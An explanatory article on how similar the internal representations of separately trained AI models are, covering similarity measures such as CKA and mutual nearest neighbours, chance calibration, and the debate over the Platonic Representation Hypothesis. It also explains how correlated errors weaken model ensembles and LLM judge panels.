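# Similarity of representations across independently trained AI models and the diversity of ensembles

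## Representations, ensembles and the question of independence

Researchers have found that separately trained large language models often represent the same inputs in similar ways in their internal activations, the numbers they compute on the way to an answer. The models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Both findings matter for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models so that when one makes a mistake, the others can correct it. This only works if the models make different mistakes.

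### Three models that agree

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. In a small single-author study, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put a version of the question to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and all three recommended walking. Other tests had similar results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that the firm Opper AI then tested 53 models, of which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. A user who consulted three assistants would probably have become more confident in the wrong answer.

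The strength of such agreement as evidence depends on how correlated the models' errors are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each model picked the better response in 400 pairs, and its picks matched the reference labels on 91–93% of them. If each model erred on 8% of pairs, independently of the others, all three would be wrong on about one pair in 2,000. A unanimous verdict would then be close to conclusive, and a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. If all three always erred on the same pairs, a unanimous verdict would be wrong 8% of the time, as often as a single model's.

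The measured result is much closer to the second case. The majority was right on 93.3% of the pairs, barely more often than the average judge alone. The judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and the researchers estimate that the three votes carried about as much information as 1.41 independent ones.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a group can outperform its members. If voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters' errors may not be independent even if the voters never influence one another, because they share evidence, language, concepts and methods. For example, a witness who lies convincingly can mislead a whole jury even if the jurors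 never speak to each other.

When people call AI models "independent", they may mean that the models were trained separately or that their mistakes are statistically independent. Separate training does not guarantee that the mistakes are independent.

### What a representation is

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, write the work of each layer as an update:

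xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + f(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the token's vector as it enters layer l, and f(xₗ) is what the layer adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The model uses the vector from the final layer to compute a probability for each possible next token. A *representation* is the vector of internal activations that a model computes for an input at a given layer, so one model produces many representations of the same sentence.

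The 200th number in one model's vector has no fixed counterpart in another's, and the two vectors may differ in length. Researchers therefore compare how two models arrange many inputs, for instance whether both place a sentence about Paris near a sentence about Lyon and far from a recipe. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the available measures, distinguishes *representational similarity*, which concerns the activations of intermediate layers, from *functional similarity*, which concerns the outputs. Each gives only a partial view of how alike two models are.

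### What separate training separates

Training a neural network normally starts from random weights and adjusts them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their random starting weights were drawn separately, even when both learned from the same text or one learned from the other's outputs.

That narrow definition suits their purpose of detecting when one model descends from another. A copy keeps its parent's order of units through a great deal of further training, whereas nothing makes two networks that start separately put matching units in the same order. Zhu and colleagues identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models that share the Llama 2 architecture. The developers of one related model, Llemma, had copied the original weights and trained them on a further 750 billion tokens.

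Models trained from separate starting weights still have a lot in common. Two developers can draw on the same web pages. Most train their models on the same objective, predicting the next token, and a single developer is likely to reuse its data and methods from one model to the next. A developer can also train one model on another's outputs, a process called *distillation*, which can pass on wrong answers without copying any weights. Any of these could lead several models to make the same mistake. Overlap in training data is especially hard to check because developers may keep their data private even when they publish their weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) links this reluctance to copyright liability and competitive advantage.

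Models from different companies, or with different architectures, are not always trained separately. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. They also found that StripedHyena-7B shares layers with Mistral-7B, despite its different architecture.

A *model family* is a set of models derived from the same base model or developer line, such as Llama or Qwen. Its members may share weights or only a developer's data and methods. Closely related models can make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared two Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that also accepts images. On the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

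### What an ensemble is

An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models by taking the most common answer (voting), taking the mean of the models' scores or probabilities (averaging), or picking one model's answer by some rule (selection). Commercial products now offer looser versions of this idea. Microsoft's Model Council mode runs GPT and Claude on the same question, keeps both reports and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge, so that the user can choose "with higher confidence". Perplexity, an AI search company, has a product of the same name that sends each query to Claude, GPT and Gemini and has a fourth model write a single answer. In an article describing Perplexity's product, Thomson Reuters warns against treating agreement as the goal.

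An ensemble can also be built from a single model by sampling its answer to the same question many times and taking the most common one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how well agreement among such samples indicates correctness. On a graduate-level science test, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for about three quarters of the cases. In 48% of those cases, that answer was wrong. Repeated sampling can remove random errors, but not errors the model makes nearly every time. Adding models from other developers can correct these errors only if those models do not share them. In an exploratory check, Ding found that two smaller Claude models picked the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance.

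### How three architectures carry earlier text

A *transformer* is a network whose layers use attention to draw on all earlier tokens. For every token it has read, an attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the layer computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with every stored key. It turns the matches into weights and adds the weighted sum of the values to the new token's vector. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Because attention does not compress the earlier text, a name from thousands of tokens back can still be retrieved exactly. Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that the stored keys and values therefore grow with the text, as does the work for each new token.

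A *state-space model* (SSM) compresses the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. At each token the layer computes

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, and yₜ = C hₜ

where h is the state, x the input and y the output. The matrix A sets how much of the old state survives, B sets how the new token enters it, and C reads the result. In earlier models of this kind the matrices were the same for every token, so a layer could not keep an important word and skip the filler around it. Gu and Dao's Mamba computes B, C and a step size, which also scales the effect of A, from the current token. This allows the layer to select what it retains. Each new token costs the same amount of work however long the text is, but a layer cannot recover a detail that its state has lost.

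A *hybrid model* mixes attention layers with state-space or similar recurrent layers. Jamba2, one of the models Ben-Artzy and Schwartz study, interleaves Mamba blocks with transformer blocks. The Mamba blocks efficiently maintain a running summary of earlier tokens, while the attention layers can look up an exact earlier token. Both add to the same residual stream, so a representation in the upper layers contains contributions from both.

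The three designs differ in how information passes from one token to the next, but none of them determines the training text or the objective. A developer who trains a state-space model on the same text that others used for a transformer changes one possible common cause of error and leaves the rest in place.

### An argument in four premises

A common argument about ensembles connects internal similarity to shared mistakes and then proposes a remedy. It has four premises:

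1. Independently trained models converge on similar representations.
2. Similar representations produce similar mistakes.
3. Similar mistakes remove most of an ensemble's benefit.
4. A model with a different architecture restores independence.

Each premise can be true or false separately. The best-known version of the convergence claim comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that networks with different data, objectives and architectures are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that how much similarity researchers find depends on the training conditions and the measure they choose.

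Models with similar representations may still make different mistakes, because an answer also depends on what the later layers do with a representation. This limits how far shared representations can explain the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found, though they mention it as a possible explanation. The car-wash question illustrates how such differences could arise. Li and colleagues tracked seven open-weight models' preference for walking over driving as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. All seven curves had much the same shape, but GPT-OSS-120B's whole curve was lower, so it preferred driving at the short distance in the question while the other six models preferred walking. These curves describe output probabilities and not activations, so they illustrate the possibility without proving it for representations.

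Models with very different internals could also make the same mistakes, for example if their training texts contain the same misconception or the question is strongly misleading. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that such questions misled models more often when the wording included more irrelevant numbers. When the researchers removed the misleading framing, models that had gone along with an impossible task could often supply the common sense they had failed to apply.

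The harm to ensembles is easier to document. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The harm depends on whether the failing models choose the same wrong answer. If three of five models fail on a four-option question but choose three different wrong options, the two correct votes still win. For this reason, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) separates the correlation of errors from the rate at which failing models choose the same wrong answer. In the Colombian test that rate was 87%, so the correct answer had little chance of winning through a split among the wrong votes.

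Kim and colleagues note a general assumption that differences in data, architecture and provider make models less alike. Using a new architecture as a remedy could fail even if the rest of the argument holds, because a model that learns from the same text may pick up the same errors. It could also help for reasons unrelated to representational similarity. For example, a state-space model might lose a detail that a transformer retrieves, so the two would fail on different questions. Unless similar representations are linked to similar mistakes, a similarity score for two models' activations doesn't show whether the models will correct each other, and anyone building an ensemble has to compare their actual mistakes.

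### What outsiders can compare

Reading a model's activations requires its weights, which developers publish for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. Outsiders can study closed models such as Claude, Gemini and most of the GPT line only by sending in text and examining what comes back. Li and colleagues therefore computed the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive" only for open-weight models. For a wider comparison that included closed models, they asked each question seven times and counted the answers.

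The same limit affects what outsiders can learn about a model's origins. Kim and colleagues could look up the architecture and size of the open models on one leaderboard, but often not those of the proprietary models on another. On the second leaderboard, they found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Zhu and colleagues' tests could check for shared weights, but only with access to both models' weights.

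Outsiders can therefore count shared mistakes in any model they can query, but they need open weights to test whether representations converge and whether that convergence explains the mistakes. They can test the role of architecture only if developers disclose what they built. The need for open weights is awkward because Hossain and colleagues found a stronger error correlation among closed models. The average was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, whose activations outsiders cannot read, and 0.20 among five smaller open-weight judges on the same 400 pairs.

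## How the similarity of two models' representations is measured

Researchers who have the weights of two models can run the same n inputs through both and record the activations at a chosen layer of each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. X has d columns, where d is the number of units in the first model's layer (its *width*), and Y may have a different number. A similarity measure reduces the two tables to one number.

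### Why the columns do not match

The rows of X and Y correspond, but the columns do not, because units have no common order across models. Two models may also spread the same information over their units in different ways. Suppose one model represents two sentences as (3, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 3) and (−1, 0). Every coordinate differs, but the second pair is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so the lengths of the vectors, the angle between them and the distance between them are the same in both models.

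A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying the transformation to either table leaves the score unchanged. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists the transformations that matter in practice. Renumbering the units, rotating the space or reflecting it preserves every distance and angle. Multiplying all activations by one positive number preserves angles and the ratios between distances. An arbitrary invertible linear map can change both distances and angles, because it can stretch one direction a hundredfold while shrinking another.

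A measure should arguably ignore even those maps, because if the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, that matrix can undo any invertible linear map and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues, who brought CKA to neural networks in 2019, objected that training is sensitive to such maps. They also pointed out that the approach fails when there are fewer inputs than units. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, the rows of each table are normally linearly independent. Some invertible map then turns X exactly into Y whatever the two models have learned, so a measure that ignores all such maps gives every pair of models a perfect score.

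*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that when researchers claim two models have the same representation, their choice of which differences to ignore is part of the claim. "The same up to rotation and scale" is a different hypothesis from "the same up to any linear map", and evidence for the second does not establish the first. It also matters where in the model researchers read the activations. An attention layer uses its queries and keys only through their inner products, so one can transform all the queries and apply a compensating change to the keys without changing the model's behavior. Angles between keys therefore depend partly on accidents of the training run. Transforming the queries and keys this way does not affect the residual stream, so angles and distances are safer to compare there.

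### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the columns by comparing how each model relates the inputs to one another. The researcher first centres both tables by subtracting each column's mean. XXᵀ is then a table of n rows and n columns that holds the inner product of every pair of inputs, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. YYᵀ is the same table for the other model. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers:

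CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in A and B, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The two models may have different widths, since both inner-product tables are n by n.

Rotating or uniformly scaling a model's representations does not change the linear CKA score. Centring also removes the effect of adding the same vector to all of them. Other linear maps can change the score. Inputs whose representations lie far from the centre produce the largest inner products and so influence the score most, which makes CKA a measure of the overall layout. Variants replace the inner product with another function of two inputs, and some of these give more weight to pairs that lie close together.

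### Mutual nearest neighbours

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only the close pairs. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in the first model and N_Y(i) the set in the second. Then

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. It ignores every transformation that leaves the neighbour sets as they are, including rotation and uniform scaling.

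A small example can be worked by hand. Take six sentences: one about Paris, one about Lyon, one about a restaurant in Lyon, and recipes for soup, bread and cake. To keep the arithmetic simple, let models A and B place each sentence at a point on a line. Model A puts the restaurant near the cities, and model B puts it near the recipes. With k = 2:

| Sentence | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
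|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 | Lyon, restaurant | Lyon, restaurant | 2 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 | Paris, restaurant | Paris, restaurant | 2 |
| Restaurant | 3 | 9 | Lyon, Paris | soup, bread | 0 |
| Soup | 10 | 10 | bread, cake | restaurant, bread | 1 |
| Bread | 11 | 11 | soup, cake | soup, restaurant | 1 |
| Cake | 13 | 14 | bread, soup | bread, soup | 2 |

The models share 8 of 12 neighbours, so mKNN is 0.67. For representations on a line, linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.83 here.

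A third model, C, keeps each sentence's position on A's line and adds one coordinate per sentence, which is 40 for that sentence and 0 for the others. This adds 3,200 to every squared distance, which leaves the order of the distances unchanged. Every sentence therefore keeps its neighbours, and mKNN between A and C is 1 for any k. But the distances, which range from 1 to 13 in A, range only from 56.6 to 58.0 in C, so the six sentences are almost equally far apart, and CKA between A and C is 0.48. C is therefore more similar to A than B is when measured by mKNN, but less similar when measured by CKA.

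Making the extra coordinates longer would lower CKA towards 1/√5, or about 0.45. With 1,001 sentences on the line instead of six, the limit would be about 0.03. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that two models can agree on the order of all distances while their CKA comes close to zero, provided the inputs vary along few directions relative to their number.

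This kind of distortion seems to matter little in the models people compare. Shi and colleagues examined 136 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, and fitted curves that mapped one model's squared distances to the other's. Allowing any order-preserving curve instead of a straight line typically explained only about 0.1% of the discrepancy, or less. The remaining differences came mostly from pairs of inputs whose distances were ordered differently in the two models. A low CKA between real models is therefore more likely to reflect a different arrangement of inputs than a nonlinear rescaling of distances, though the two can't be told apart from the score alone.

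### Four other measures

**Canonical correlation analysis** (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, and it is unchanged by any invertible linear map. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which a model's activations vary least, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. A linear map can change which directions those are, so the SVCCA score is unchanged only by rotation, uniform scaling and shifts. SVCCA detects whether the main directions of the two models carry linearly related information. It weights each correlation equally, regardless of how much variance the direction explains.

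**Procrustes distance** is the difference that remains after rotating or reflecting one table to match the other as closely as possible, which is the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. It reflects differences in the distances between rows, including differences in overall scale. Researchers who want to ignore scale have to normalise both tables first.

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists how dissimilar each model's representations are for every pair of inputs, then computes the rank correlation between the two models' lists. Because only ranks count, RSA ignores any change that preserves the order of the dissimilarities. With Euclidean distance as the dissimilarity, models A and C in the example would get a perfect score. Unlike mKNN, RSA covers all pairs, so with 1,000 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours account for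 about 1% of its comparisons.

**Model stitching** tests whether one model can use the other's representation to perform a task. The researcher connects the first model's early layers to the second model's later layers through a small layer, usually a linear one, then trains only that connecting layer and measures how much accuracy the combined network loses. Stitching ignores any difference that the connecting layer can undo and any information that the later layers do not use. Unlike the other measures, it requires training and a task with right answers, so the result also depends on how well the connecting layer is trained.

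### Width: unrelated representations can score high

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that reading a CKA of 0.8 as strong similarity and a CKA near 0 as none can be badly misleading when a layer has many units relative to the number of inputs.

To see how badly, fill X and Y with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and give both tables d columns. The two have nothing to do with each other. After centring, each of the d² entries of XᵀY has an expected square of n − 1, so the numerator of CKA averages d²(n − 1). In XᵀX, the d entries on the diagonal have an expected square of (n − 1)(n + 1), and the other d(d − 1) entries have an expected square of n − 1. Together they make d(n − 1)(n + d), which is also roughly the value of the denominator. Dividing gives

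CKA ≈ d²(n − 1) / [d(n − 1)(n + d)] = d / (n + d)

With d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, two unrelated representations score about 0.80.

When inputs far outnumber units, the formula reduces to d/n, the rate at which Gröger and colleagues find that the chance level grows. When d grows and n stays fixed, it approaches 1, as they prove the chance level does. The formula also agrees with an exact result from Shi and colleagues, who calculate the average CKA over all random re-pairings of the inputs as √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1). PR is the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions a representation effectively uses. For the random tables above, PR is about 803, so the average CKA is 803/999, which is again 0.80.

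The reason is the same as for model C. In 4,096 random dimensions, an input's inner product with itself is about 4,096, while its inner product with another input is typically around 64, positive or negative. Both models' tables therefore have large numbers along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and this shared pattern largely determines the cosine.

Trained models' representations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so their chance level tends to be lower than this formula gives. If both participation ratios were 50, CKA between unrelated representations would average 0.05 on 1,000 inputs. Width alone does not determine the chance level, so it has to be calculated for each pair of layers.

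This problem barely affects mutual nearest neighbours. If the two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected score is about 0.01, whatever the width. But in the six-sentence example, chance alone would give 0.4, so the 0.67 between A and B is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Gröger and colleagues found that RSA also stays near zero for unrelated representations, while the Procrustes score rises with width much as CKA does.

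The distortion remains even when two representations really are similar. Suppose two wide representations share enough signal that their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. A calculation like the one above gives an expected score of (0.25n + d) / (n + d). In the 4,096-unit case this is 0.85, compared with 0.80 for an unrelated pair. More inputs reduce the distortion, but lowering the chance level to 0.05 for isotropic features of this width would take about 78,000 inputs.

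Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations with several kinds of random numbers. They also passed the same inputs through two unrelated random networks, and CKA still rose with width. They then compared trained vision models in families whose members differed in width but shared the same architecture, data and training objective. On a fixed set of 1,024 images, the score a pair needed to exceed chance rose with the two models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

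### Depth: the best of many comparisons

Researchers seldom know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400.

The highest of many scores is likely to be high even if the models are unrelated. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around the chance level, the highest of four would average about one standard deviation above that level, and the highest of 1,024 more than three. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so a real search amounts to fewer independent attempts than the number of layer pairs it compares. But Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit on the inflation that holds even without independence and grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. In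 their simulations with random layers, the highest CKA was clearly higher for networks of 128 layers than for networks of two.

Width and depth together inflate the best raw CKA score. Every pair of layers has a chance score above zero because of the layers' width, and deeper models have more pairs to compare, so at least one is more likely to score high by chance. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so the best raw CKA can rise with model size even if the models are not becoming more alike.

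### Calibration against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the data themselves. For a single pair of layers the procedure is:

1. Compute the observed score s, with each row of X paired with the row of Y for the same input.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Each model's own geometry is unchanged, but the Paris sentence in one model may now be paired with the soup recipe in the other.
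3. Repeat the shuffle K times. The researchers recommend at least 200.
4. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s and take the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With α = 0.05 and K = 200, it is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Compute the calibrated score: (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

The last formula assumes a measure whose maximum is 1. A perfect match still scores 1, and any score within the normal range of chance becomes 0. If the representations are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time. The same shuffles give a p-value, equal to (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1).

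In the 4,096-unit example, the threshold would be just above 0.80. The unrelated pair would usually get 0. The weakly related pair would get (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.25, which is the value it would have with unlimited inputs.

CKA can also be corrected analytically. *Debiased* CKA leaves out each input's inner product with itself, the source of the shared diagonal, and averages zero under shuffling. Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated CKA closely matched it. Shuffling has the advantage of working for any measure, including those for which nobody has derived a correction.

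To calibrate the best match over layers, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model in each round, recomputes the scores of all layer pairs and records the highest. The threshold comes from these K maxima, so it accounts for the search for the best pair. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because the maximum of many calibrated scores still rises with depth. The procedure takes little compute for CKA and mKNN, since shuffling only relabels inner products or neighbours that have already been computed. Comparing two models took a few seconds on an older graphics card.

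The guarantee depends on the inputs being interchangeable. If a test set contains ten sentences from each of a hundred articles, a free shuffle separates sentences from the same article, so the researcher should shuffle in a way that keeps them together.

A more serious objection is that correcting the best score for chance can penalize a model for a layer that didn't produce that score. Shi and colleagues point out that the chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and that the threshold for the best score is close to the highest chance level anywhere in the two models. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 and its highest chance level is 0.20, while a large model's figures are 0.55 and 0.35. Ignoring small fluctuations, the calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the small model now ranks higher, even though the large model's best score may come from a layer where chance was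 low.

This happened with three sizes of LLaMA-1, an early family of language models from Meta. The rank correlation between model size and the best CKA with vision models went from 0.68 before calibration to −0.85 after it. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but they show how much the procedure can affect the result. Choosing the layers in advance, for example the middle and last layer of each model, avoids the search. The problem affects mKNN much less because its chance level is the same for every layer. In the data of Gröger and colleagues, mKNN still rises with model size after calibration, while most of the rise in CKA disappears.

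### What a similarity score has to report

A similarity score of 0.6 between two models is hard to interpret without knowing, among other things, which inputs were used. Two models may agree on one kind of text and differ on another, so a score measured on encyclopaedia captions is weak evidence of their similarity on program code. Shuffling the inputs to estimate the chance score does not correct for features that make almost any two models look alike. For example, if half the inputs are in French and half in English, two models can score well above chance merely because both separate the languages.

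A report should state whether the researchers chose the layers in advance or searched for the best match. It should also say how they reduced a text of many tokens to one vector, such as by averaging, and how they processed the activations before comparing them. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that similarity to vision models at middle depth, measured by either CKA or mKNN, rose with model size when they clipped extreme activations and then scaled each vector to unit length. It fell with model size when they only scaled the vectors.

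The number of inputs affects even mKNN. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of photographs and captions from 256 to 16,384 and kept k at 10, the median mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger set, so the score depends on finer distinctions between inputs. Raising k in proportion to the number of inputs kept the score roughly stable, at least for k between 10 and 100. Researchers can therefore compare mKNN values from two studies only if they know k and the number of inputs in each.

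A report of similarity should also include the measure used and the score expected by chance. In the photograph test, the raw score fell by a factor of about eleven when the number of inputs rose from 256 to 16,384. The chance level fell even more, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score rose from roughly twice the chance level to about fourteen times.

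## Whether independently trained models converge on the same representations

"Convergence" can mean that two models are more alike than expected by chance, that models grow more alike as they become more capable, or that they are approaching a single representation. None of these implies the next. A similarity score can be far above chance without rising as models become more capable, or it can rise from 0.05 to 0.15 and stop there.

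Much of the evidence comes from comparing language models with vision models. Two language models might have similar representations simply because they were trained on the same web pages. Shared text cannot explain why a model trained only on photographs has representations similar to a language model's.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh, Cheung and colleagues, proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and modalities (kinds of data, such as text or images) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis predicts that models will agree on how similar any two inputs are, even if they use different coordinates to represent them. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the real events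 behind them.

They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using mKNN with k = 10. They grouped the models by performance on 19 image-classification tasks, and models in the more successful groups had more neighbours in common. But competence is hard to separate from training data in this set, because 47 of the models had each been trained on a different collection of realistic or synthetic images. A model trained on artificial patterns could be both weak and unusual because of that training.

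Their best-known test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model receives the images and the language model receives the captions. For each image and its caption, mKNN finds the ten nearest images and the ten nearest captions, then measures how many of those images and captions belong together. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision models had learned to label images or fill in hidden patches, and others, from the CLIP family, to match images with text. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared all layers and kept the highest score.

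The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Among the vision models, CLIP models, whose training included text, matched the language models best. Language models that were more similar to a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that two models shared on average 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

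"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. It then used mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), which measures how much two models agree on which inputs are most similar. It preferred this metric partly because it may not matter exactly how dissimilar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. Much of the later dispute is about whether agreement on near neighbours can support a claim about a shared model of reality.

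### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. A representation that serves many tasks must meet more constraints, and fewer representations can meet them all. The second is capacity, because if one representation is best, larger models are more likely to come close to it. The third is a preference for simple solutions. Deep networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models, which would keep them from using their spare capacity for idiosyncratic representations. A rise in similarity with model size would fit any of the three causes, so the trend alone can't show which is responsible.

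They also describe an idealised world in which convergence can be proved. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event without losing any information. A *contrastive learner* learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, its best representation f satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

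where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other and c is a constant. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* of a and b, which is positive when they occur together more often than chance. In this world, the images of two events occur together exactly as often as the sentences about them. A vision learner and a language learner therefore end up with the same table of inner products, up to the constant.

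Images and sentences do not carry exactly the same information. A picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech, and no description conveys everything about watching an eclipse. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions made language models' representations more similar to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues also mention that models might converge because researchers build similar systems, since they use the same hardware and want models to behave like people.

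*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even perfect agreement between models would not show that they represent reality. It applies a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. If a brain state responds to dogs but also to horses in bad light, its correlation with dogs does not show whether it stands for "dog" or for "dog or badly lit horse". Similarity measures have the same limitation, since two models that both mistake the horse for a dog can be as similar to each other as two models that tell the animals apart. The paper argues that determining what a state represents requires studying how the rest of the model uses it.

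### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image-caption test on 204 pairs of models and corrected the scores for chance by shuffling the inputs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity to vision models correlated with language ability. The correction lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but it stayed near 0.85 for mKNN. They found the same contrast between CKA and mKNN when they compared language models with video models, although small video models matched poorly however good the language model was.

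A variant of CKA that compares distances only between very close pairs showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They therefore limit their *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis* to convergence on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because agreement on the whole geometry implies agreement on neighbours but not the reverse.

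The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 but stayed positive, and part of the fall may come from the correction itself. Shi and colleagues showed with the LLaMA-1 models that calibrating the best score over all layers can reverse a trend. When they fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end, and processed the activations as in the original study, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend with language-model size. They conclude that the question of global convergence is still open, and their result removes much of the reason for ruling it out.

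### Larger evaluation sets

With only 1,024 images to choose from, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two models can then agree because the collection contains no closer match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

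Researchers kept the original 1,024 image-caption pairs as queries and enlarged the collection searched for neighbours, first to one million pairs and then to 15 million. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap of the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. When they increased the number of neighbours compared in proportion to the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap hardly changed.

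Shi and colleagues reply that the fall with k fixed at 10 is at least partly due to scale. In a larger dataset, as in their own enlarged photograph set, the ten nearest neighbours cover much shorter distances. The original study and the enlarged one therefore compared the models at different resolutions and got different answers.

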